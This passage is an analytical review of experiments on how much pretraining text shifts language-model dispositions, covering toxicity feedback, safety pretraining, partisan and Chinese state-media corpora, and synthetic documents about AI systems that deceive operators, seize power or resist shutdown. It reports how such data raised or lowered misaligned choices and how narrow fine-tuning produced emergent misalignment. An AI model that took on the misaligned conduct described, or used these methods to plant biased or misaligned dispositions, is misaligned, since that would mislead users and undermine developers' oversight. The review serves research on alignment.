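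Models that received feedback only late in training were more toxic than models that received it throughout, and the gap was wider when the late stage was shorter. Korbak and colleagues show the toxicity results for these runs only as curves, but they give figures for a parallel experiment on leaking personal information. The score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the last half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. Extending feedback from the last tenth to the last half, a fivefold increase, therefore lowered the score by about a fifth.

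*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* suggests that learning good behaviour from the start is easier than forgetting bad behaviour later. An Alignment Forum summary with the same title calls this the Fresh Start Hypothesis and says there isn't strong evidence for it yet. The models trained with feedback throughout also received two to ten times as much feedback as those that got it only later, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

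The late conditional runs were also at a disadvantage because the "good" and "bad" markers were new to the model. Adding them initially made its behaviour and abilities worse, much as new vocabulary did in the Armenian project. This effect lasted for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter late stage. The markers also make the dose hard to state. According to the forum summary, only about 5% of sentences counted as good, which would be around 17 million of the 330 million tokens.

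Conditional training is also an odd way to change a disposition, because the model learns to write both toxic and non-toxic text, and a marker in the prompt determines which it produces. The models tended to produce toxic text when prompted with the "bad" marker.

### Safety data at different points in pretraining

More recent work uses larger models and rewrites harmful text instead of just scoring it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages with context and warnings, producing more than 100 billion tokens. They also turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and into educational articles about ethics.

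The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different data mixes, instruction-tuned them with safety examples, and then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
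| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 8.4% also involves a special warning tag that the researchers scattered through harmful pages during pretraining. A search method called SafeBeam then discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% seems to depend on this search rather than on a change in what the model would write without it.

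Before the mathematics training, every model had a compliance rate near zero, including the one pretrained on unfiltered text. The safety examples had taught them all to refuse, and a small amount of unrelated training undid much of this in the standard model. This is some of the better evidence that refusal can be a response format that a model loses as quickly as it learns. Before any instruction tuning, the base models had compliance rates of 44% after standard pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining.

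Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same data to study timing. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe text only. They added the rewritten text, refusals and moral education after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never, so the models trained with safety data for 600 billion, 480 billion, 240 billion or 0 tokens.

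With ordinary sampling, the base models that began receiving the safety data at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never received it was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model that started at 20% was the safest. SafeBeam worked best when the tags had been present from the beginning. The amount of safety data alone can't explain these results, since the model with the most was not always the safest. But the error bars cover only the variation from repeated sampling, and only one model seems to have been trained for each starting time, so the order of the 20% and 60% models could be due to chance.

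This seems to contradict Korbak and colleagues, who found that feedback worked best when used from the start. The results may differ because Korbak and colleagues' late models had spent half or more of their training on unfiltered text, whereas Sam and colleagues' delayed models had trained only on safe text and had less to unlearn. A released base model has usually trained on a great deal of web text, some of it toxic, so Korbak and colleagues' experiment is the closer match for continued pretraining. Sam and colleagues' latest start also left 240 billion tokens for training, hundreds of times more than a typical run on dispositions.

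### Toxic text that makes correction easier

The poor results from safe-only text fit an earlier finding in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added toxic text. They trained Olmo-1B models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. They trained two models on each mix, using different seeds.

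They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts the model's activations away from a "toxic" direction as it generates text. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and each cell gives one score for each of two prompt sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
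|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

About 2 billion tokens of 4chan made the uncorrected model more toxic by 8 and 15 points, yet after every correction it was less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a correction can target it with less damage. The strong-steering row overstates the benefit, because steering raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.23 in the 4chan model and only 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering is a fairer comparison, because the losses were 2.65 and 2.63. With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% toxic text and shrank beyond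 that.

For a token budget, this means a shift measured in the base model can reverse direction after correction. Anyone who tested only the base models would have concluded that the 4chan text did harm.

### Whether style is cheaper than values

None of these studies measured style and values in the same models at several doses, so they can only be compared indirectly. Korbak and colleagues come closest to testing both in one experiment. They trained models to avoid toxic text and personal information, and to follow PEP 8, a guide to Python code layout, which is almost purely a matter of style. They report a significant gap between early and late feedback for toxicity and personal information, but don't report one for code layout. This suggests that late feedback came closer to matching early feedback on layout, though avoiding insults isn't a value in the way that choosing honesty under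 pressure is.

Toxicity and willingness to help with harm seem to be separate. Filtering out bad text made models write less toxic text in the 2023 experiments, but made them comply with more harmful requests in the work of Maini and colleagues. The models and tests were different, so this isn't conclusive, but the number of tokens it takes to clean up a model's language is probably not a good estimate of the number it takes to change its conduct.

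The doses don't show that tone takes fewer tokens to shift than other dispositions. Gehman and colleagues used perhaps 165 million tokens per pass on a model with about 120 million parameters, or 1.4 tokens per parameter. Tice and colleagues used only 0.07 tokens per parameter of documents about well-behaved AI systems, and report a larger proportional drop in the behaviour they measured. Neither team looked for the smallest dose that worked.

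Style seems to shift after few tokens partly because the change is easy to detect. Every reply shows whether a model has adopted an assistant's format, so a few dozen replies are enough. Changes in toxicity are harder to detect because toxic passages are rare. If 1.6% of passages are toxic, it takes about 2,900 passages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. For a 40% rate of deceptive choices, it takes about 80 questions to have the same chance of detecting a halving. But a classifier can grade thousands of passages with little effort, while someone has to write the questions about deception and defend their wording.

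Toxicity tests also tend to resemble the training. Korbak and colleagues scored their models' output with the same classifier that had scored the training text, which is similar to testing a model's honesty only on situations from its training documents. A fairer test would vary tone and values separately, with one corpus about rude but honest assistants and another about polite but deceptive ones, and measure both traits at each dose. Format probably takes less training to change than values, given how well a thousand examples work, but for toxicity there is no good evidence either way.

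## Continued pretraining on partisan corpora

Political leaning is closer to a value than swearing is, and people on every side have written plenty of text that expresses it. The standard experiment on whether such text can shift a language model's political leaning, from 2023, used two models from 2019 and a political test that has since drawn heavy criticism.

### Six corpora and two small models

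Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, trained copies of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six corpora: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news outlets and from Reddit. The centrist Reddit corpus came from non-political forums. The researchers chose established media sources to learn whether text that isn't overtly hateful or toxic can still bias a model. They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful to avoid creating hateful models.

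The paper states the size of the shifts only for RoBERTa, which is a limitation because RoBERTa isn't a base model in the usual sense. It learns by filling in masked words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next token.

| Reddit corpus | Posts | Tokens per post | Tokens in one pass | Posts before / after 20 January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 796,939 | 44.5 | 35 million | 237,525 / 558,125 |
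| Centre | 952,152 | 34.7 | 33 million | 417,454 / 534,698 |
| Right | 932,132 | 50.4 | 47 million | 374,673 / 558,400 |

Feng and colleagues describe the six corpora as about the same size but don't give the number of news articles. An article is many times longer than a Reddit post, so the news corpora could be much larger in tokens if the corpora were matched by number of documents.

They also don't compare the corpora with the original training data, but a rough estimate is possible. RoBERTa's developers used about 160 gigabytes of text and GPT-2's used about 40. At 4.5 bytes per token, that is around 36 billion and 9 billion tokens. One pass over a Reddit corpus was therefore about 0.1% of RoBERTa's original training data and 0.4% to 0.5% of GPT-2's.

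Training could run for up to 20 passes, or about 700 million tokens for the left-leaning Reddit corpus. The peak learning rate was low, at $2 \times 10^{-5}$, but the batch size was only 32 examples, so each pass took many steps. Even if the researchers packed the posts into sequences of 512 tokens, 20 passes with a linear decay would give a summed learning rate of about 0.43. That is more than ten times the sum for the billion-token run in the section on rewarming. Unless training stopped after a pass or two, too low a learning rate is unlikely to explain small shifts.

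### How the models took a political test

The team used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the rich are too highly taxed". Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement. A weighted sum of their answers places them between −10 and 10 on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from liberal to conservative.

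The researchers gave RoBERTa each statement followed by "I [mask] with this statement". They added up the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "support" among its ten most likely completions, did the same for words such as "disagree" and "oppose", and took the larger total as the answer. They counted an answer as strong if the totals differed by more than 0.3, so a change in that difference from 0.29 to 0.31 could move a model from "agree" to "strongly agree".

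GPT-2 wrote free responses, which a second model classified as agreement or disagreement. People checked 110 responses from a range of models, and the classifier matched their judgments on 97% of the 80 that took a clear stance. The other 30 had no clear stance, and the researchers used the classifier's confidence to filter out such cases. GPT-2's responses were often off topic. For example, it responded to a statement about mothers' duties at home by writing about women entrepreneurs and hiring white men.

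### Most of the shifts were small

Continued pretraining generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest shift Feng and colleagues report came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. They call most other shifts relatively small and suggest that a model's original leaning is hard to alter.

| Source of text | Average change in RoBERTa's social score | Average change in its economic score |
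|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.61 |

These averages may understate the effect, because movements in opposite directions may have partly cancelled. If they were averages of absolute changes over the three corpora from each source, the 6-point shift alone would bring the Reddit figure to at least 2. The averages also don't support the paper's claim that news influences economic values more than social media does, since Reddit moved both scores further.

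A shift of 0.9 is small on a 20-point scale, but the 14 unmodified models that Feng and colleagues tested had economic scores only 0.87 from the centre on average.

Part of the shift in social scores could come from a general habit of disagreeing. Most of the test's social statements are conservative, so a model that picked up an argumentative tone from Reddit would score as more liberal even if its views hadn't changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because right-leaning text generally moved models the other way.

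The researchers also tested the partisan versions of RoBERTa outside the questionnaire, by fine-tuning each on the same examples to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 and the version trained on right-leaning posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored 85.1 and the right-leaning version 86.9. These gaps are small and could reflect which insults appeared in each model's training text, but they show that the partisan text still affected the models after further training.

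### More text and more passes

Feng and colleagues then tried to make RoBERTa hyperpartisan by training it on larger corpora for more passes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat but never came close to 10 or −10. Feng and colleagues plot the trajectories without giving the scores at each amount of training, and they don't separate the effect of extra text from that of extra passes. The experiment therefore gives no usable estimate of how quickly returns diminish, or of whether a fixed number of tokens is better used on more text or more passes.

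The failure to reach the extremes is also weak evidence that the model was resistant to training. A score of −10 requires the strongest possible answer on every relevant statement, and few people who post in left-leaning forums would give those answers. If continued pretraining moves a model towards the average opinion in its corpus, the score should level off there, however many tokens are used. A more extreme corpus might have moved the model further with the same number of tokens.

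The comparison over time is similarly ambiguous. The researchers split each corpus at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump first became president, and trained separate models on the two parts. The model trained on later text usually ended up further from the centre, which they interpret as a sign of growing polarisation. There were exceptions on the economic axis, where RoBERTa ended up further left after training on later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on earlier ones.

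However, the later Reddit corpora were larger than the earlier ones. The left-leaning corpus had 2.3 times as many posts, the right-leaning one 1.5 times and the centrist one 1.3 times. Part of the apparent polarisation could therefore come from training on more text. The hyperpartisan experiment suggests that extra text had limited influence, which favours polarisation as the explanation, but samples of equal size would have shown which explanation is right.

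### Unstable answers to political questionnaires

The main critique of the test is by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They gave it to ten chat models and found that many wouldn't answer in the required format. Without an instruction to choose an option, the most compliant model gave a valid answer to 75.8% of the statements, and four models gave none at all. Of 12 earlier studies that used the test on language models, 10 had forced a choice. (Feng and colleagues were among the exceptions.)

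Rewording the question changed the results considerably. Asking Mistral 7B how it "perceives" each statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. Similar rewording moved GPT-3.5's two scores by 1.7 and 2.5 points. Both differences are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election, and larger than every average shift in the table for RoBERTa.

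Answers changed again when the models could write freely. GPT-3.5's answers switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in an essay or blog post on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did so on 23. No answers switched in the opposite direction. The multiple-choice format therefore seems to encourage agreement, whatever the statement.

The results of Feng and colleagues still have some value. Röttger and colleagues tested chat models, and a before-and-after comparison with fixed wording cancels any effect the wording has on both versions. Feng and colleagues also tried seven prompts and six ways of paraphrasing the statements, and called the models' answers moderately stable. But Röttger and colleagues point out that GPT-2 was the least stable model in those checks. The 6-point shift is probably real, but an average shift of 0.6 points could easily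 be an artefact of one wording.

Researchers have since developed more reliable measures. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) uses political questions from the World Values Survey with 30 variations of the prompt, and finds that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, use 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They present each statement in 72 ways and sample 30 answers to each version, so a model that answers inconsistently scores near zero instead of appearing to hold a view. They also report eight policy areas separately rather than reducing a model's politics to a single point.

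The older test is still used. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites evidence that different questionnaires place models on the same side. This reasonably justifies using the test to find the direction of a model's leaning, but estimating a token budget also requires knowing how large the leaning is.

### Chinese state media and Llama 2

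A brief search found no study that repeats the left-right experiment on a modern decoder, the type of next-token model that most chatbots now use. Some studies change political opinions through instruction tuning, but this trains a model on examples of how to answer, so it provides little evidence about the effect of ordinary articles. The closest modern test concerns support for a government.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on up to 64,000 Chinese news articles scripted by the government. They trained one comparison model on other state-controlled news with the same topics and dates, and another on random Chinese web pages. They then gave every model standard post-training in English. They asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system and recorded how often each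 model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no difference.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time. Guessing an average of 1,500 tokens per article, that is about 10 million tokens, or 0.0005% of the 2 trillion in Llama 2's pretraining. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less than the scripted news did. Part of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text in general, and the comparison with matched news articles makes it unlikely that topic alone explains the rest.

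A win rate doesn't measure the size of a shift, because a model that became slightly warmer in every answer would win every comparison. But the sample answers suggest a large change by the end of training. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on random web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy. Waight and colleagues also report a full replication with Llama 3.1.

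Few articles were probably needed, for reasons that don't apply to American politics. Llama 2 had been trained on relatively little Chinese, so there was little earlier text to offset the articles' influence. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar characters, such as Japanese. Scripted news also repeats the same phrases, which Waight and colleagues expect to make a message easier for a model to learn. Reddit users, by contrast, express left-wing views in many different ways, and they write in English, which already makes up much of the training data of any English-trained model.

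### Partisan text the models had already read

Base models have already been trained on a large amount of political text before continued pretraining adds a partisan corpus. Ceron and colleagues estimated how much by classifying random samples of documents from open training corpora, excluding code and mathematics.

| Corpus | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
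| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 7B, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

The percentages are approximate. On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. It also labelled 14% of neutral articles as partisan. If it mislabelled ordinary web pages at even a fraction of that rate, those errors could make up a good part of the totals.

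Across the eight policy areas, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in their training documents ($r = 0.88$). Most models already showed this pattern before post-training. This is consistent with models learning political views from their training text, but the stances in the different corpora were very similar, so a model's views might match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. The correlation also doesn't measure how far a different mix of documents would have shifted the models' views.

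State media is another kind of political text. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, shared long passages with state-coordinated media. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search to state media in 114 languages.

These shares suggest why the amount of partisan text that shifted RoBERTa might shift a current model less. If partisan documents are of average length, Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on up to 350 billion partisan tokens, and the left-leaning Reddit corpus would equal about one ten-thousandth of that. If RoBERTa's original pretraining data had a similar political share, it contained around 2 billion partisan tokens, and the same Reddit corpus would equal nearly 2% of them.

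A model's resistance to change probably doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of text it was pretrained on, since the effect of new text on loss hardly depended on the length of pretraining in experiments by Wang, Tissue and colleagues. Experiments on RoBERTa and GPT-2 can show that ordinary partisan text usually moves a model in the expected direction, but not how many tokens a current model would need. Those models also had no stable assistant character whose politics could change. Repeating the experiments on Olmo 3 7B with several amounts of left- and right-leaning text would be more informative, because researchers could count the political documents in its pretraining data.

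## Documents about how AI systems behave

When a base model continues a prompt in the voice of an AI assistant, it draws on its training data for how such an assistant behaves. Some of that data describes machines that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that such text makes AI systems behave worse, because models learn from it what an AI system is likely to do and then do the same. If so, documents about well-behaved AI systems should make models behave better.

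The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks post-training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. This objection applies to finished assistants, so a base model's tendencies could still depend heavily on the documents about AI in its training data.

### Filtering out text about AI and adding more of it

Tice and colleagues compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what they had read about AI systems. Each had 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion of midtraining. There were four main versions:

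- The baseline model trained on the text as it was.
- The filtered model trained on text from which a blocklist had removed most mentions of AI, along with stories about hostile robots and other intelligent non-humans.
- The positive model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of both stages.
- The negative model trained on the unfiltered text plus the same amount of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly.

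Claude Opus 4.5 used blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety to write 2,671 test questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. Other language models then wrote thousands of documents based on each question, as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts or film plots. In each document, an AI system faces a situation similar to the one in the question, takes one of the two actions, and has reasons for rejecting the other. Claude also wrote 1,503 questions from a textbook, and these had no matching documents.

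On the article questions, the baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the negative model 51% and the positive model 9%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40%, 22%, 40% and 6%, in the same order. The positive documents therefore worked just as well on the textbook questions, even though none of them had been written to match those situations. The negative documents raised the rate slightly on the article questions but not on the textbook questions.

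The filtered model shows how much the existing text contributes. The blocklist removed about 50 billion tokens from the two stages, and the misaligned rate fell by 14 points. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of positive documents lowered it by 36 points. Comparing the two by token count understates the effect of removing relevant text, because Tice and colleagues designed the blocklist to catch nearly all of it, even if that meant removing a lot of harmless text. For example, it caught a podcast excerpt that was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course.

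The dose can also be measured against the 50 billion tokens the blocklist caught. If those tokens included all the relevant text in the baseline's training data, the 500 million new tokens in the later runs would equal 1% of them, compared with 0.09% of all training tokens. The proportional formula would still predict a shift of less than a point. Proportion alone could explain the results only if the text relevant to these choices were a small fraction of what the blocklist caught.

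### The same documents at three points in training

The positive model trained on its documents from beginning to end, so its 9% is weak evidence about continued pretraining. Tice and colleagues therefore trained more models, with the documents only in midtraining or only in a continued run of 1 billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were replay. The last column of the table below gives the learning rate summed over all steps, multiplied by the share of target text.

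| Documents added | Target tokens | Share of the stage or run | Share of all training | Summed rate on target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 1% | 0.09% | 0.013 |
| Continued run | 500 million | 50% | 0.09% | 0.013 |

The next table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The final column gives the rate for the same models after instruction tuning and preference training, with no system prompt.

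| Documents | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Positive, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Positive, continued run | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Negative, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% |
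| Negative, continued run | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

The continued run had the largest effect on the base model in both directions, using one-eleventh as many tokens as the longest treatment. After post-training, the positive continued run was still about as good as using positive documents throughout (15.2% and 13.2%, within each other's error bars).

More surprisingly, extra documents early in training seem to have reduced the effect on the base model. The models trained on documents throughout had the same synthetic midtraining mix as the midtraining-only models, plus 5 billion more tokens during pretraining, but they ended up 3 points closer to the baseline for positive documents and 16 points closer for negative ones. Early text loses influence as training goes on, which would explain why the extra tokens added little, but not why they reduced the effect. Perhaps a model that already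 predicts such documents well learns less from more of them, so the ordinary midtraining text has a relatively larger effect. Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for several of these patterns.

The learning rate had reached zero at the end of midtraining. The continued run raised it to $2.25 \times 10^{-4}$, three quarters of the pretraining peak, then lowered it to zero along a cosine curve. The run took about 238 steps of 4.2 million tokens each, and the learning rates at those steps add up to about 0.027. Holding the rate at the lowest value used in pretraining, $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, would have made that sum about a ninth as large. The result is therefore for 500 million tokens with the learning rate raised most of the way back to its peak, and the same documents might do much less at a low rate.

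The midtraining-only models had the same target tokens, the same peak rate and, as the first table shows, the same summed rate on target text. The main differences were the concentration of the documents, which made up half of the continued run but only 1% of midtraining, and the amount of ordinary text that came between and after them. The higher concentration does not seem to have made the documents more effective. When Tice and colleagues repeated the positive treatments on filtered text, the misaligned rate was 2.3% with documents in midtraining and 2.8% with a continued run.

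Tice and colleagues think that much less data could have achieved similar results, because the midtraining models usually came close to their final rates early in the stage. They tested the models every 2,000 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens, of which only about 84 million were synthetic. One or two hundred million synthetic tokens might therefore have been enough, but confirming this would take separate, shorter runs.

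500 million tokens spread over 2,671 questions is about 187,000 per question, less than the smallest amount that Slocum and colleagues tried for a single false fact. But situations in which an AI system deceives its operators have a lot in common, so documents about one can teach a model how to answer questions about another. The results on the textbook questions suggest that this happened.

The number of documents is less certain than the number of tokens. The whole synthetic collection averages about 740 tokens per document, but documents in the part for late training seem to be longer. OpenAI counted about 340 million tokens in 230,000 documents from that part, or nearly 1,500 each. At that length, the continued run contained about 340,000 documents, roughly 125 per question.

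### Why positive documents had the larger effect

When the documents were included throughout training, the positive ones shifted the misaligned rate by 36 points and the negative ones by 6. In the continued runs, where the documents came late, the shifts were 44 and 29 points, so most of this asymmetry disappeared. The negative result for the full run is also odd because the negative model became substantially less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of negative documents in its training text hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their setup that would explain this.

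The remaining difference depends on the scale. The positive continued run removed 98% of the misaligned choices that there were to remove, and the negative one added 52% of those that it could have added. In log-odds, calculated from the average rates, the shifts were about 4.5 and 1.2. (The first figure is imprecise, since small errors matter a lot when a rate is below 1%.)

One likely reason is that the baseline had already trained on a great deal of text about dangerous AI, so more of it was less informative than documents about AI systems that resist temptation, which are rare on the web. In the research on transfer to Python, earlier training similarly reduced the value of new text. A fair test would train the filtered model, whose training data contained little of either kind, on equal amounts of positive and negative documents and compare how far each shifts its dispositions.

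Tice and colleagues offer an explanation for why adding positive documents worked better than removing negative text. The positive documents often show an AI system considering a harmful action, seeing its appeal and turning it down. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AI systems in high-stakes situations, so it had little basis for choosing. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why positive documents worked better than negative ones, because the negative documents also describe the option that the AI system rejected.

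The test format may also have contributed. During midtraining, all the models were trained to choose the right answer to multiple-choice questions. If an aligned action looks like a right answer, this training would reinforce the effect of the positive documents and counteract that of the negative ones.

### What the multiple-choice test can show

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are a narrow test of behavior. They explain that models of this size can't carry out long tasks with tools, and that they preferred to train many small models on different data rather than a few large ones. They also checked the questions in two ways.

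GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, was given the same questions. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the options are labeled correctly. It also shows that the two options are easy to tell apart, so a model could learn which kind of option its training documents present favorably without acquiring any wider tendency to behave that way.

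Some of the published sample questions contain wording that hints at the aligned answer. In four of five examples, the aligned option includes a drawback introduced by "even though" or "despite", while the misaligned options tend to include a reason introduced by "since" or "as". Switching the order of the options doesn't remove this clue, and the textbook questions may contain it too because they come from the same writer. Rewording the options would show whether the clue affects the results.

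The other check used emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly in general. Fine-tuning the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports made them choose misaligned actions much more often, so the test does respond to misalignment unrelated to the synthetic documents. However, the positive model was no better protected than the others, and a little training on bad advice could override what it had learned about AI systems.

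The effect on personality tests was similarly limited. The positive documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but made little difference to the five broad traits, such as agreeableness, that psychologists use to describe personality. Tice and colleagues suggest that the documents have a fairly narrow effect on personality. When OpenAI trained a larger model on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, it also found little effect beyond questions that resembled the documents.

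### One run per condition

Tice and colleagues say they didn't repeat runs with different seeds because pretraining cost too much. A full run, including post-training, cost about $35,000. But repeating each continued run five times and testing the base models would have been cheap. A continued run of a billion tokens is less than a five-hundredth of the total, so at the same rate it would cost about $60. The documents would cost more than the training, at roughly $250 for 500 million tokens.

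The runs on filtered text partly fill this gap. In these runs, positive documents lowered the misaligned rate from 31% to between 2% and 4%, whichever stage they appeared in. Across the two versions of the web text, all six models trained with positive documents had misaligned rates below 10% on both sets of questions, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain smaller differences, such as those between the three stages.

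After post-training, the model with the positive continued run also scored lower than the baseline on capability tests. Its average across seven tests was 47%, compared with 49% for the baseline, and its score on MMLU, the exam-style test, was 47%, compared with 53%. The negative continued run left the average at 49%, so further training alone probably didn't cause the drop, but again there was only one run of each.

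### Kind robots in fiction

The most serious objection is that the documents resembled the test. Tice and colleagues investigated this by training models on two collections of fiction instead, again during midtraining and on filtered web text. One contained 5,219 mostly long stories, adapted from public-domain novels to include a friendly AI character. The adaptation of *Huckleberry Finn*, for instance, added a happy and loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous character whose newly invented name had its own token.

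| Collection | Tokens | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI characters in classic fiction | 881 million | 169,000 tokens |
| Stories about the newly named character | 346 million | 12,000 tokens |
| Documents based on test situations | about 500 million | about 1,500 tokens |

Both kinds of fiction did substantially worse than the documents based on the test situations, even though the first collection was the largest of the three. Prompting the model to act as the newly named character lowered the misaligned rate compared with the unfiltered baseline, but filtering alone also lowers it, so this is weak evidence that the stories worked.

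Tice and colleagues accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. They also suggest that fiction is a diluted source, since most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, and that small models may not be able to apply examples from low-stakes adventures to decisions about power and deception. If dilution is the problem, a developer could use more stories, or cut them down to the scenes in which the AI character makes a choice. If similarity to the test explains the difference, more stories won't help much, and the 500-million-token result applies to a particular family of situations rather than to good conduct in general.

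The number of target tokens is a poor measure of dose when the documents differ in kind. The two collections of fiction contained 881 million tokens, all of them target text by the usual definition, but they had less effect than a smaller number of tokens about AI systems making decisions.

### Five million tokens about compassion for animals

Far fewer tokens can change a score when developers have paid little attention to the value being tested. *Alignment midtraining for animals* tested compassion towards animals for this reason. Its documents, mostly written as institutional reports, describe competent organisations taking animal welfare into account and getting better results by doing so, but never tell the reader to care about animals.

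One of its experiments, which started from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, is directly relevant to self-fulfilling misalignment. The researchers generated two sets of 5,400 documents. The first described AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest as naturally developing empathy for animals, while the second discussed animal welfare without mentioning AI. Each document had up to 2,500 tokens, so each set had at most 13.5 million, less than a millionth of the 15 trillion tokens in the model's pretraining. The model trained on the first set gave noticeably more compassionate answers than the model trained on the second. Text about what AI systems are like may therefore shift an AI character more than text about the value alone.

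The study's best-known figures come from another experiment, which started from the instruction-tuned version of the model and compared training on documents with training on question-and-answer pairs. Each set had about 2,500 examples. The model trained on documents scored 77% on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions about situations that affect animals, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40%.

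The first model learned from every token of its documents, a total of 5.12 million. The second learned only from the answers, which averaged 74 tokens and totaled about 0.19 million. The first therefore learned from about 27 times as many tokens, a difference of nearly five doublings. If each doubling added about 8 points, the difference in tokens would account for the whole 36-point gap. That rate is plausible, since going from 5 million to 19 million tokens in the charter experiments of Baines and colleagues added 21 points, or about 11 per doubling, although on a different test.

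The study describes its result as a comparison of two complete training methods, since developers usually leave the questions out of the loss. It doesn't claim to separate the effect of form from the effect of dose. To do that, the researchers could have roughly equalised the token counts by training one model on about 90 documents or the other on about 69,000 answers.

The scoring may also have widened the gap. Another language model graded each answer on up to 13 points, including whether it cites evidence, offers alternatives, considers later consequences and discusses trade-offs. A model just trained on 74-token answers may write short answers, which have less room for all this. The effect of further training supports this reading. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning with no particular connection to animals, the score of the model trained on question-and-answer pairs had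 risen from 40% to 52%. The document-trained model had fallen to the same level, so its advantage was gone.

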